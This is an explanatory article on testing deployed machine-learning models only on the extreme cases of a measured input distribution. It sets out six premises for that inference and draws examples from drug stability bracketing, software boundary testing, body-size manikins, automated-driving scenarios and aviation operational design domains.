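# Testing Deployed Models on the Extreme Cases of a Measured Input Distribution

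## Why test only the extremes, and what the inference assumes

In extreme-case testing, testers first use logs, sensors or surveys to estimate which inputs users send to a machine-learning model and how often. This estimate is the measured input distribution. They then run the model on the extreme cases, which are the inputs farthest from typical on some measured variable, such as the loudest recordings or the longest documents. If the model passes, they infer that it will also handle the milder, untested inputs.

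Drug makers and software testers use versions of the same reasoning. A pass on the extremes implies something about the other cases only under further assumptions, which are easier to see in these older uses than in machine learning.

### Too many inputs to test

Exhaustive testing means running a system on every input it could receive, which is infeasible when inputs have more than a handful of variables. Suppose 20 variables describe an input and each takes 10 levels. There are then 10^20 combinations, and a machine that ran a billion tests a second would need 10^11 seconds, or a little over 3,000 years, to test them all. Faster machines hardly help, because each further variable multiplies the number of combinations by ten. A computer a thousand times as fast could cover only three more variables in the same time.

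The number of combinations grows quickly even in fairly small systems. In *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning*, Herbold and Haar (2020) counted the possible combinations of settings for common learning algorithms, allowing only a few values for each setting. One decision-tree program with ten settings had 2,304 combinations, and a neural-network classifier with 18 settings had 45,349,632. They ran 33 of the classifier's combinations, changing one setting at a time from its default.

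Testers work from a test suite, a finite list of inputs with a rule for what counts as a pass on each. They can use a measured input distribution to fill the list in two ways. One is to draw inputs at random, which gives a representative sample, but an input that arrives once in 100,000 has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing among 1,000 draws. The other is to choose the extremes. Twenty variables have 40 extremes, a low and a high for each, so 40 tests cover them one at a time. Testing every combination of lows and highs would take 2^20 tests, or about a million. Both figures are tiny compared with 10^20, but testers who use only the extremes don't directly observe how the model behaves in the middle.

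### Bracketing in drug stability testing

Drug regulation has written rules for testing only the extremes. A company has to show how long its medicine keeps, so it stores batches and tests them at intervals, often over several years. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common technical requirements for medicines, lets makers reduce this testing in its guideline Q1D. The text is in the European Medicines Agency's *Bracketing and Matrixing Designs for Stability Testing of Drug Substances* (2002). Under a bracketing design, the maker tests only the extremes of certain factors, such as dose strength, container size or how full the container is.

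The guideline's worked example is a product in three strengths (50, 75 and 100 mg) and three container sizes (15, 100 and 500 ml). Testing three batches of every version would take 27 sets of samples. The bracketing design takes twelve, because it tests only the weakest and strongest doses, each in the smallest and largest containers. The maker never tests the 75 mg strength or the 100 ml container.

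Q1D explicitly assumes that the stability of any intermediate level is "represented by the stability of the extremes tested". Bracketing is inappropriate under Q1D if the maker cannot demonstrate that the strengths, sizes or fills it selected are "indeed the extremes". If the extremes differ in stability, the maker must treat everything between them as no more stable than the less stable one. For example, if the 50 mg version lasted 24 months and the 100 mg version lasted 36, the maker could claim at most 24 months for the untested 75 mg version.

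The condition is harder to meet than it looks. When container size and fill both vary, Q1D warns makers not to assume that the largest and smallest containers are the extremes. It lists other properties to compare, including wall thickness and the ratio of headspace (the air above the product) to volume. Suppose a 15 ml bottle holds 12 ml of liquid, which leaves 0.25 ml of air per millilitre of product. A 500 ml bottle holding 450 ml has about 0.11 ml of air per millilitre, and a 100 ml bottle holding only 20 ml has 4 ml. If oxygen spoils the drug, the 100 ml bottle is the worst case, but a maker who tested only the smallest and largest bottles would miss it.

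The assumption about intermediate levels has to rest on what the maker knows about the product, because the tests include no intermediate levels. Q1D permits bracketing most readily where the strengths are nearly the same mixture, such as capsules with different amounts of one powder blend, and it generally excludes cases where different strengths contain different excipients (the inactive ingredients). Using one blend gives some reason to expect the same chemical reactions at every dose, but if the ingredients differ, the middle strength could break down in a way that neither extreme does.

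The method has remained in regulatory guidance. The FDA's *Q1D Bracketing and Matrixing Designs for Stability Testing of New Drug Substances* (2003) is the nonbinding American edition. ICH's *Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), a draft that merges Q1D with related guidelines, keeps the assumption and the condition almost word for word. It adds that the strengths should have stability trends that one could reasonably consider similar, which comes close to asking makers to justify the assumption directly. According to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026), a notice from a society of regulatory professionals, ICH has since adopted a final version with several modifications.

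### Boundary values in software

Software testers have a comparable technique, boundary-value analysis, which has been in textbooks for decades. The tester groups valid inputs that the program should treat alike, then tests at the edges of each group. The idea, according to Herbold and Haar, is that if a loop (a piece of code that repeats) works for zero repetitions, for one and for the maximum, it should work for every number in between.

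Here too, knowledge of the system being tested supports the inference. Suppose a form accepts ages from 18 to 65. Its code compares the age with each limit, and a likely mistake is to write "greater than 18" instead of "at least 18". Tests at 17, 18, 65 and 66 catch that mistake and the matching one at the upper limit. A test at 40 adds little, because 40 goes through the same two comparisons as 39 and 41. Nobody can point to such a pair of comparisons in a neural network, because its output depends on a great many numbers set by training.

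Herbold and Haar studied whether the old technique was still useful for testing machine learning libraries, the software that trains models and produces predictions. Their "smoke tests" checked only whether training and prediction ran without crashing. They found that the textbook method did not transfer directly, because it treats each input variable separately, although the variables interact, and considers only single values, although a learning algorithm can also fail because of how values are distributed. So they extended the notion of a boundary to whole datasets. They tested numbers close to zero and numbers close to the largest that a 64-bit format can hold, about 1.7 × 10^308. They also tested heavily skewed data, data with a single huge outlier, all-zero data, data with 10,000 categories per variable, and training data in which every example had the same label. In one test, the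 training values lay between 0 and 1 and the values for prediction between 100 and 101.

Herbold and Haar ran these tests on 53 classification and 19 clustering algorithms in Weka, scikit-learn and Spark MLlib, three established libraries, and reported eleven previously unknown bugs. The dataset with the largest numbers exposed eight of them. In Weka, seven classifiers shared a fault that could use up all available memory. The tests near zero caused fewer problems. Herbold and Haar suggest this is because a number too small to represent often becomes zero, which causes trouble only in division, whereas a number too large becomes an infinity or an invalid value and disrupts all the arithmetic after it.

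One of the other three bugs crashed a scikit-learn classifier on the dataset of zeros. That dataset was extreme because its values did not vary, and a tester who had measured only their size would have classed it as ordinary. Herbold and Haar would have missed six of the eleven bugs if they had tested every algorithm only at its default settings, and one memory failure appeared under only one of the 19 combinations of settings they tried.

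This is good evidence that testing extreme inputs finds faults with little effort. It is much weaker evidence that passing at the extremes means the inputs in between will work too. A crash at an extreme is a fault regardless of what happens in the middle, but inferring anything about the middle from a pass requires further assumptions, which the study did not set out to test. Only four of the 22 smoke tests found any bugs, and Herbold and Haar leave open whether the others are ineffective or suited to other libraries. They also did not assess the quality of the trained models, so a classifier that ran to the end but got every answer wrong would have passed.

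### The six premises

For a deployed model, the inference from "it passed on the extremes" to "it will pass on what users send" needs six premises.

1. The measurement shows the inputs the model will meet. The logs, sensors or surveys have not missed some group of users or recorded their inputs wrongly.
2. The chosen cases are extreme in the variables that matter. This is Q1D's condition, and both the half-empty bottle and the dataset of zeros show how a tester can breach it. It applies equally to edge cases, which are rare on one measured variable, and to corner cases, which are rare on two or more at once.
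3. Failures are monotonic, so that a model which fails at some level of a variable also fails at every more extreme level in the same direction; or else the failure region, the set of inputs on which the model fails, has some other shape that reaches the tested cases.
4. Failures are separable, each arising from one variable on its own, or the interactions (failures that need two or more variables to take particular values together) are few enough for the suite to cover.
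5. Deployed inputs stay within the measured range.
6. A pass in the test predicts a pass in use. The test conditions resemble real ones, the scoring rule tracks what users need, and the model would give an acceptable answer again if someone sent it the same input.

Let B be the set of inputs whose every measured variable lies between its lowest and highest recorded value, E the extreme cases in the suite, and D the inputs that arrive in deployment. If the record is accurate (premise 1) and users stay inside it (premise 5), then D lies within B. If the measured variables are the ones that matter (premise 2) and failures have a suitable shape (premises 3 and 4), then a model that passes on all of E passes on all of B. Under premise 6, the test verdicts also hold in use. Together, the six premises imply that a model that passes on all of E passes on all of D. If we drop any one premise, the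 conclusion no longer follows, though it may still be true.

The argument needs all six premises, so small doubts about each add up. If a tester is 95 percent confident in each premise, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 6 × 5 = 30 percent, and is about 26 percent if the doubts are independent (1 − 0.95^6). These are the chances that the argument for the model's safety is unsound, not that the model fails.

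The drug maker decides which strengths and container sizes to sell, so it has a complete list of them and knows the smallest and largest without a survey. It can therefore justify premises 1 and 5 easily. The programmer of the age form can do so almost as easily, because the specification fixes the range and the code can reject anything outside it. The developer of a deployed model has a harder time justifying them, because it has only a record of what people happened to send.

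### A speech transcriber

In this invented example, a company runs a model that transcribes recorded speech. Over three months, it logs a million clips and notes three things about each.

| Logged variable | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise (decibels) | 30 | 50 | 85 |
| Speaking speed (words per minute) | 80 | 150 | 240 |
| Clip length | 2 seconds | 25 seconds | 40 minutes |

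The company builds a suite of six conditions with 50 clips each. Each condition sets one variable to its lowest or highest value and holds the other two at their medians. The transcriber passes a condition if it gets at most 10 percent of the words wrong across the 50 clips. It passes all six, and the company concludes that the transcriber will do as well on everything its users record.

Each premise could be false. The logs may contain only clips from people who kept using the product. If workers on a loud factory floor gave up in the first week because their transcripts were nonsense, 85 decibels is only the loudest level at which anyone kept using it (premise 1). Loudness may be the wrong measure of noise, because a steady fan at 85 decibels can do less harm than a second voice at 55 (premise 2). A noise filter might switch on at 60 decibels and remove soft consonants, which would ruin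 clips between 60 and 70 decibels but not those at 85, where people shout and the consonants survive the filter (premise 3). The model may handle fast speech in a quiet room and slow speech in a noisy one, but fail to detect where words end when the speech is fast and the room is noisy, a combination absent from all six conditions (premise 4). A hospital may sign up next month and send recordings two hours long (premise 5). The company may have made its noisy clips by mixing recorded noise into studio speech. Real speakers in a noisy room raise their voices and turn away from the microphone, so the model could pass the test on these clips and still fail on real recordings (premise 6).

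## Which inputs count as extreme in a measured distribution

The transcriber company picked its six test conditions one variable at a time. Other ways of measuring extremeness would have led it to different clips in the same log. Premise 2 depends on this choice because it requires the tested cases to be extreme in the variables that matter. Premise 1 also matters, because every measure of extremeness starts from the log and misses whatever the log is missing.

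### Four measures on eleven clips

Suppose the company tries several measures on eleven clips, noting only background noise and speaking speed. Clips A to D come from a quiet office where people talk fast. Clips H to K come from a workshop where people slow down to be heard over the machines. Clips E, F and G belong to neither group.

| Clip | Noise (decibels) | Speed (words per minute) | Near neighbours | Mahalanobis distance | Hull vertex |
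|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 190 | 3 | 1.38 | yes |
| B | 45 | 180 | 3 | 1.04 | no |
| C | 45 | 200 | 3 | 1.39 | yes |
| D | 50 | 180 | 3 | 0.83 | no |
| E | 50 | 125 | 0 | 2.10 | yes |
| F | 60 | 150 | 0 | 0.00 | no |
| G | 70 | 175 | 0 | 2.10 | yes |
| H | 70 | 120 | 3 | 0.83 | no |
| I | 75 | 120 | 3 | 1.04 | no |
| J | 75 | 100 | 3 | 1.39 | yes |
| K | 80 | 110 | 3 | 1.38 | yes |

The simplest measure is the percentile on one variable, which is the share of recorded inputs at or below a given value. A tester who takes the lowest and highest value of each variable picks clips A and K for noise and clips J and C for speed. This requires no information about how noise and speed vary together, but it leaves out clip G, in which someone talks fast in a loud room.

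Joint density considers the variables together, and an input is extreme if few recorded inputs lie near it. In the table, two clips are neighbours if they are within 10 decibels and 20 words per minute of each other. Clips E, F and G have no neighbours. The tester has to choose these limits, and the result depends on them. With a limit of 25 words per minute instead of 20, clip F would have two neighbours, E and G.

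Mahalanobis distance is the distance of an input from the average, after allowing for the spread of each variable and the correlations between them. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of the input's values, μ is the list of averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how each pair varies together. With two variables the formula becomes

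D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²),

where z₁ and z₂ are the input's distances from the two averages in standard deviations and r is the correlation. In the table the averages are 60 decibels and 150 words per minute, the standard deviations are 14.5 and 36.1, and r is −0.78. Clip G is only 0.69 standard deviations above average on each variable, yet its D² is about 4.4. Clip K is 1.38 above on noise and 1.11 below on speed, and its D² is 1.9. K is farther out on both variables but follows the pattern of the log, in which loud clips are slow, and G goes against it.

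If the data follow a normal distribution, inputs at the same Mahalanobis distance have equal probability density, and D² has a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables. Epifanio, Vinué and Alemany use this fact to set a cut-off in *Archetypal analysis*. With two variables, 95 percent of inputs have a D² below 5.99. The measure can mislead when the data are not normal. For example, Clip F resembles no other clip, but its distance is zero, the lowest possible, because it lies exactly at the average.

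The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains every recorded input. With two variables, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points, and its vertices are the points where the band bends. Six of the eleven clips are vertices. For any weighted sum of the variables, at least one vertex has the highest value in the data. So if a clip's difficulty were some weighted sum of noise and speed, a tester could include the hardest recorded clip by testing all six vertices, without knowing the weights. If difficulty were noise plus half the speed, for example, the hardest clip would be G.

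A suite of one-variable extremes would therefore miss both F and G. Of the four measures, only joint density would pick out F. None of the measures uses the transcriber's output, so they can't show which clips it gets wrong. If the transcriber learned mostly from office and workshop recordings, clip F could well be harder for it than clip K.

### Edge cases and corner cases

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines edge cases and corner cases in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Both definitions use the operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions in which the developers intend a system to work. EASA's ODD gives a range and a distribution for each operating parameter, and the range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. As in the six premises, an edge case is rare on one parameter, and a corner case is rare on two or more at once.

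These definitions are based on rarity, not distance from the centre. The two agree for a variable with a single peak, but they differ in the clip data. Suppose the full log had the same shape as the table, with few clips near 60 decibels and few near 150 words per minute. Clip F would then be a corner case because it is rare on both variables, even though it is in the exact centre of the data. Clip K, near the end of both ranges, would also be a corner case. Clip G would not, because 70 decibels and 175 words per minute are each common enough, and only the combination is rare.

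Other authors use "corner case" for inputs like G. In the survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) describe a definition by Vater and colleagues in which an edge case has one parameter at its boundary, while a corner case combines parameters that are each normal. Their example is moderate rain on a curved road in dense traffic with sudden braking. Because definitions differ, two teams could both report that they had tested the corner cases without having any test in common.

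The survey's own definition of an edge case adds that the situation must need specific design attention and must occur often enough across a full fleet to be a problem. Whether an input is too rare to matter therefore depends on how many inputs the system receives. A clip that comes up once in 100,000 looks negligible to one user, but the transcriber company would have ten of them in its three-month log.

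EASA presents the concept paper as early guidance, not a settled rule. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it says sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month public comment period and a second proposal planned for 2026. Engineers have continued to use the concept paper in the meantime. For example, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) takes its requirements from it.

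### Inputs that are unusual in some other way

Extreme cases are easy to confuse with outliers and several other kinds of input. EASA defines an outlier as an input outside the range of at least one operational design domain (ODD) parameter. If the transcriber's stated range ends at 85 decibels, a clip at 85 is extreme and a clip at 95 is an outlier.

Data are out of distribution when they come from a different distribution than the training data, regardless of where their values fall. Recordings from a new hospital could average 50 decibels and 150 words per minute and still be out of distribution. The loudest clip from the population that supplied the training data is extreme but in distribution.

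Attackers make adversarial examples by altering an input slightly so that the output changes a lot. An altered clip has almost the same noise, speed and length as the original, so if the original was typical, the altered clip would not be extreme on any of the four measures.

Testers also collect inputs that a model failed on, which are useful for checking whether a repair worked. But this collection depends on the model's answers, so it changes with every new version, whereas the loudest clip in the log is the same whichever model the company runs. Failures can also lie anywhere in the measured range, so passing a handful of repaired ones does not show that the model works between any two points in that range.

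An inlier, in EASA's terms, breaches premise 1. It is an erroneous value that happens to fall inside the range, such as a temperature in the wrong units. If one version of the transcriber's app reported clip length in minutes while the log assumed seconds, a 40-minute recording would appear as 40 seconds, and the longest clip in the log would look ordinary. A novelty, also an EASA term, breaches premise 2. It lies inside the ODD on the existing parameters but would have been outside it if the developers had included a parameter they left out. A clip with a second voice in the background could be a novelty, since the log has no variable for the number of speakers. A company that replays logged conversations as tests doesn't have to choose variables, though it still depends on the log being complete.

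Unusual inputs are not always difficult. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of a strange object far from the road, which is an anomaly in the data but poses no challenge to the car.

### Body sizes

Designers of vehicles and workplaces can't try a driver's cab on every possible driver, so many try it on boundary manikins, which are computer models of people with extreme body measurements. They expect a design that fits these boundary cases to also fit people with less extreme combinations of measurements (Högberg, Brolin and Hanson, 2015, *Accommodation levels for ellipsoid versus cuboid defined boundary cases*). This resembles testing a deployed model on extreme inputs, and ergonomists have checked how many people fall within the chosen extremes.

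Högberg and colleagues cite a study in which Swedish vehicle manufacturers commonly used only two manikins, a small woman and a large man chosen by height. A more careful designer takes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile on each of several measurements, and these ranges together form a box. Each range holds 90 percent of people, but the box holds fewer because a person has to be inside every range at once. With three independent measurements, it holds only 0.9³, or 73 percent.

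Högberg and colleagues counted how many of 2,208 women from an army survey fell inside the box for each of four sets of three body measurements. The box held 83 percent of the women when the measurements were highly correlated and 73 percent when they were nearly unrelated. An ellipsoid that follows the correlations, which amounts to a limit on Mahalanobis distance, held between 89.8 and 90.4 percent in every set.

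The box also includes body shapes that almost no one has. In one of the sets, height and shoulder height had a correlation of 0.97, yet four of the box's eight corners combined a height at the 95th percentile with a shoulder height at the 5th, or the reverse. Högberg and colleagues warn that designing for such corners can make a product needlessly large or expensive. The equivalent mistake in model testing is to test inputs that nobody sends, and perhaps to reject a good model for failing them.

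The shortfall grows with the number of measurements. In *Comparing Univariate and Multivariate Analysis of Anthropometric Measurements from 3D Body Scans*, Ackermann and Wischniewski analyzed ten measurements that matter for a desk and chair, using scans of 2,313 adults in northeast Germany. On all ten measurements, 53 percent of the men and 52 percent of the women fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Another 23 percent or so of each sex fell outside that range on only one measurement.

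Ackermann and Wischniewski then tried principal component analysis, a technique that replaces correlated measurements with a few uncorrelated combinations, such as overall size. Three components accounted for about 80 percent of the variation. In the space of these components, they drew a sphere around 90 percent of the people and placed 26 boundary cases on its surface. They used the smallest and largest value of each measurement among those cases to set new ranges, most of which were wider. These ranges held 78 percent of each sex, much more than the percentile box did but well short of 90 percent. One likely reason is that the three components left out a fifth of the variation. Another, which they raise, is that some components were not normally distributed.

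Archetypal analysis searches for extremes directly. Epifanio and colleagues look for a small number of archetypes, each a weighted average of real people in the data, such that weighted averages of the archetypes reproduce everybody as closely as possible. Formally, the method chooses archetypes zⱼ, and for each person i a set of weights αᵢⱼ that are not negative and add up to one, to minimise

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − Σⱼ αᵢⱼ zⱼ‖²,

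where xᵢ is the list of that person's measurements. Weighted averages can't reach beyond the archetypes, so the best archetypes lie far out, on the convex hull of the data.

Epifanio and colleagues applied archetypal analysis to 2,420 US Air Force personnel measured in 1967, using six dimensions that matter for a cockpit. They removed the most extreme 5 percent by Mahalanobis distance and then computed seven archetypes. Six corresponded to extremes of the first two principal components. The remaining one was a man between the 66th and 87th percentile on five dimensions but only at the 10th for arm reach. According to Epifanio and colleagues, no combination of the principal components yields him. He matters to a cockpit designer because he needs a large pilot's legroom but has a small pilot's reach. The seven archetypes reproduce the population only approximately, so some real people lie outside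 the region they span.

Better geometry can't account for a variable that nobody measured. Ackermann and Wischniewski had to leave out two of the relevant standard's twelve measurements, both concerning the backrest, because the data did not include them. Reed and Flannagan (2000), in *Anthropometric and Postural Variability*, report a larger gap in the design of driver stations. When drivers could adjust the seat and other components over a wide range, differences in posture mattered nearly as much as differences in body size. Two drivers with identical measurements may sit quite differently, and manikins chosen by body size alone don't represent that. This is a failure of premise 2, and a tester who looked only at the body measurements could not have noticed it.

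### Foreseeable ranges in recorded traffic

Regulators of automated driving have made a measured range part of the safety requirement. UN Regulation 157, approved in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver. These systems must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", so someone has to decide which situations are foreseeable.

Extreme inputs can be defined partly by a list of situations. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) explains how the international standard ISO 34502 builds its list from risk factors in perception, traffic and vehicle control. For highway traffic, the standard combines three types of road section, two manoeuvres by the car itself (keeping or changing lane) and four by another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating or slowing down), which gives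 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 scenarios.

The other part is how fast, how close and how hard the vehicles move in each scenario, which engineers determine from recorded traffic. Nakamura and colleagues (2022, *IEEE Access*) used real-world traffic data to define reasonably foreseeable ranges for such parameters. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) cite that article as one of several that choose their parameters without further justification, and set out to measure how much the choice matters.

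De Gelder and Op den Camp used drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. They simulated each selected manoeuvre once as recorded and once in a simplified form described by a few numbers, as in UN Regulation 157. They did this with each of four models of a careful driver controlling the car, then compared the results of the two versions on collisions and two measures of near-collision. Even this large a dataset contained no collisions or near-collisions, so they also varied the initial gap between the vehicles from 2 seconds down to 0.2.

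The regulation described a braking vehicle ahead by its speed before and after braking and its average deceleration. This description did poorly for most combinations of driver model and criterion, mainly because the driver model passed the simplified version when it failed the recorded one. The exceptions were cases where one driver model failed almost every run of either version.

An invented example shows how an average can hide a danger. A car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for one second and then at 2 m/s² for three, slowing to 16 m/s over 83 metres. A car that brakes steadily at the same average, 3.5 m/s², also takes four seconds to slow to 16 m/s but covers 92 metres. The two cars have the same starting speed, final speed and average deceleration, yet the first leaves the car behind it nine metres less room. A tester could run every extreme of those three numbers without ever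 trying a car that brakes hard first and then gently.

The error could also go the other way. Treating a cut-in as an instantaneous lane change generally led to false alarms, because the car behind had less time to react than in the recorded manoeuvre. Adding the other vehicle's average acceleration improved the match. No description was best for every scenario, driver model and criterion. De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that future versions of the regulation require a justification of the chosen parameters. They tested simulated driver models, not automated driving systems on sale, but their results are direct evidence that premise 2 can fail even when the log is good.

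### How long a record lasts

Suppose the company has chosen the right variables and takes the loudest clip in its log as the upper end of the range. If the loudness values of the n logged clips and the next clip are independent draws from one continuous distribution, each of the n + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the next clip exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). After a million clips, that is about one in a million.

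The company, however, cares about the next three months rather than the next clip. By the same argument, the largest of n logged values and m new ones is among the new ones with probability m/(n + m). If another million clips arrive, there is a 50 percent chance that at least one is louder than every clip in the log. If the log's six limits behave independently, the chance that all of them hold for another million clips is (1/2)⁶, or under 2 percent.

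This result holds for any shape of distribution, but it needs independent draws, and clips from the same place are not independent. If noise depended entirely on the workplace and the million clips came from 2,000 workplaces, the effective n would be 2,000. The next new workplace would then set a record with a probability of one in 2,001. If people's use of the product changes after the measurement, the calculation no longer applies. The company also can't use it to predict how far a record-setting clip will exceed the old record.

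### When almost every input is extreme

The one-variable measure counts more inputs as extreme as the number of variables grows. With ten independent variables, the 5th-to-95th percentile ranges jointly hold 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, of inputs. The other 65 percent fall outside at least one range and so count as extreme. With 20 independent variables, 88 percent do. For ten ranges to jointly hold 90 percent of inputs, each must hold about 99 percent, or roughly the 0.5th to the 99.5th percentile. A log of 1,000 inputs has only about five values beyond each of those limits, so the tester would have very little data for estimating them.

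A box defined by 20 input variables has about a million corners, and hardly any inputs fall near them. If the variables are independent, the chance that an input lies beyond the 5th or 95th percentile on all 20 is 0.1²⁰, or one in 10²⁰. A test suite made of these corners would consist almost entirely of inputs that no user sends.

Mahalanobis distance is less useful for identifying extreme inputs when there are many variables. With 100 independent, normally distributed variables, the squared distance averages 100, and 95 percent of inputs have a distance between 8.6 and 11.4. Almost no inputs lie near the mean of the distribution, and the most extreme inputs are only slightly farther from it than typical ones.

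Even with an enormous log, the convex hull can also exclude typical new inputs. If inputs have 50 independent variables, each normally distributed and rescaled to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, a new input will typically lie about √50, or 7.1, from the centre. The hull of a million logged inputs extends in that direction only as far as the farthest recorded input does. Along any one direction fixed in advance, the recorded values follow a standard normal distribution, and the largest of a million such values is usually just under 5, so the new input falls outside the hull.

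The chance that a given recorded input reaches as far as a new input in the new input's direction is about 2.4 in a billion, averaged over new inputs. The new input can be inside the hull only if at least one recorded input reaches that far, and with a million recorded inputs the chance of this is at most 0.24 percent. With 100 variables, most new inputs would be outside the hull unless the log held at least 10¹⁶ inputs.

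Real variables are correlated, which moderates all of these figures and is why the ten body measurements gave 52 percent rather than 35. Still, a tester who describes text or images by hundreds of variables should expect nearly every new input to be outside the hull of the old ones. A model that works on new inputs must then be working outside the hull, so being outside it is hardly a warning of failure. Using only a few variables makes the geometry manageable again, but the tester has to choose which ones, and the motorway simulations show how that choice can go wrong.

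### Covering an operational design domain

Even with two variables, a convex hull can include too much. The hull of the eleven clips takes in the gap between the office and the workshop. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, object to hulls for this reason, since they may enclose regions outside the true ODD. Their alternative places a small bell-shaped function around each recorded input. The function αᵢ(x) is 1 at the recorded input i and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these into

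α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)),

and they count x as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold, which they set with recorded inputs held back for the purpose. If the developer has examples that are known to lie outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby functions until it excludes them.

Suppose clip F were missing and the functions had widths of 5 decibels and 10 words per minute. A new clip at 60 decibels and 150 words per minute would have an α of about 0.015, even though it would be inside the hull of the other ten clips and have a Mahalanobis distance of zero. A domain like this is only as complete as the recordings, but it has inner edges as well as outer ones, so a tester can look for extreme cases around the gap.

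Once developers have stated a domain, they have to show that their tests cover it. EASA's concept paper calls for test data that cover the whole ODD, not only its extremes, but does not specify how to demonstrate this. Stefani and colleagues propose a procedure and try it on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divide each variable into intervals, or bins, and consider coverage complete when every relevant combination of bins contains at least one test scenario.

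Five variables describe an encounter: the relative altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the closest approach, and the system's previous advice. Dividing them all into bins gives 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues fix the other aircraft in level flight and ignore the previous advice, which leaves 192,000. They remove combinations they judge unable to lead to a collision. For example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at most 3,200 feet per minute can't close a 1,500-foot gap in ten seconds. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. After both removals, 76,416 combinations remain.

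Their existing test data had 1.97 million rows and covered 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6 percent. Stefani and colleagues expected a low figure because nobody had designed the data for coverage, but the result shows that even a test set this large can leave almost all of a domain untested. The procedure also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

Testing only the extremes of the three remaining variables would have taken eight cases, one for each corner of the box. Stefani and colleagues remove six of these as harmless, much as half the corners of the body-size box matched no one. The most dangerous encounters have almost no vertical separation, which is the middle of the range from −1,500 to 1,500 feet, so a tester who chose only extreme altitude differences would have missed them.

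Some of the reductions need more support than others. The altitude limit follows from the aircraft's top vertical speed. Removing the diverging encounters seems harder to justify, because an aircraft moving away could turn back before the closest approach, and the altitude limit allows for such a change. By far the largest reduction, 99.7 percent, comes from setting aside the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice, so the coverage figure doesn't apply to encounters in which both aircraft climb or descend.

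The level of detail is also a choice. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes a procedure for writing ODDs that gave a more detailed domain than earlier ones for the same collision-avoidance task. A finer division produces more combinations, so the same tests cover a smaller share of them. Stefani and colleagues stress that a single tested scenario in a bin does not show that the system behaves correctly throughout the bin.

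## Monotonic failure: when passing at the ends covers the middle

We can infer that a model works in the middle of a range from passes at the two ends only if its failures follow a suitable pattern. The main pattern that premise 3 proposes is monotonic failure, which lets a few tests cover every input in the measured range. But the premise is a claim about the model, so even a perfect log of inputs can't establish it.

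### One variable

Suppose a variable runs from a to b, and higher values are harder for the model. Failure is monotonic if a model that fails at x also fails at every higher value. A pass at b then covers the whole range, because a failure at any lower value would imply a failure at b.

The transcriber's errors plausibly increase with background noise, since a louder noise of the same kind hides more of the speech. This pattern would not hold if a noise filter switched on at 60 decibels and spoiled clips up to 70, as in the earlier example.

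Speaking speed is different, because speech can be too slow as well as too fast. The transcriber might fail below 100 words per minute and above 220, and pass at every speed in between. Failure is then monotonic on each side of some intermediate speed. The company needs two tests, at 80 and 240 words per minute, but it doesn't have to know that intermediate speed. If the transcriber passes both, it passes at every speed between them.

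Measurements of speech recognition roughly fit this pattern. In *Factors affecting ASR performance* (2026), a study of Indian languages, word errors in Hindi were highest for slow speech, possibly because of hesitations or noise, and fell as people spoke faster. In other languages, errors rose at high speeds. Errors were also higher for very short recordings and rose gradually for long ones. *Learning Speech Rate in Speech Recognition* (2015) also found that slow speech was the main difficulty. The company should therefore test both ends of speed and length. These are average trends, though, and a particular transcriber could still do badly in the middle of the range. The 2015 study found that systems trained on fast speech did much worse on slow speech, and the reverse. A transcriber trained on fast office talk and slow workshop talk could therefore conceivably do worst at the speeds in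 between.

Monotonic failure is a weaker requirement than a steadily rising error rate, because a dip or bump in the error curve breaks premise 3 only if it crosses the error limit. Suppose the transcriber gets 2 percent of words wrong at 40 decibels, 4 percent at 50, 3 percent at 60 and 12 percent at 70. With the company's limit of 10 percent, it fails only at 70 decibels, which is consistent with monotonic failure. With a limit of 3.5 percent, it would fail at 50 and pass at 60, which would break premise 3.

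### Several variables

Suppose there are d variables, and the tester knows the harmful direction of each. One input is at least as harmful as another if it lies at least as far in the harmful direction on every variable. Failure is monotonic if a model that fails on some input also fails on every input at least as harmful.

The measured ranges form a box, and at one of its corners every variable is at its harmful end. When failure is monotonic, moving a variable toward its harmful end never turns a failure into a pass, so a model that passes at that corner passes everywhere in the box. If the model failed on some input inside the box, it would still fail after the first variable was moved to its harmful end, then the second, and so on through all d variables. The input would then be at the worst corner, so the model would fail there, which contradicts the pass. The proof also allows for interactions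 between variables, provided that they obey the same rule. For example, if loud and fast speech cause a failure only together, the worst corner has both.

A tester who doesn't know in which direction each variable is harmful can test all 2^d corners, since one of them must be the worst. In general, no smaller number is enough, because the model could fail only at a skipped corner and pass every test. Its failures would still be monotonic, with every variable harmful in the direction of that corner. Three variables have 8 corners and ten have 1,024. Each direction that the tester can establish halves the number of corners to test.

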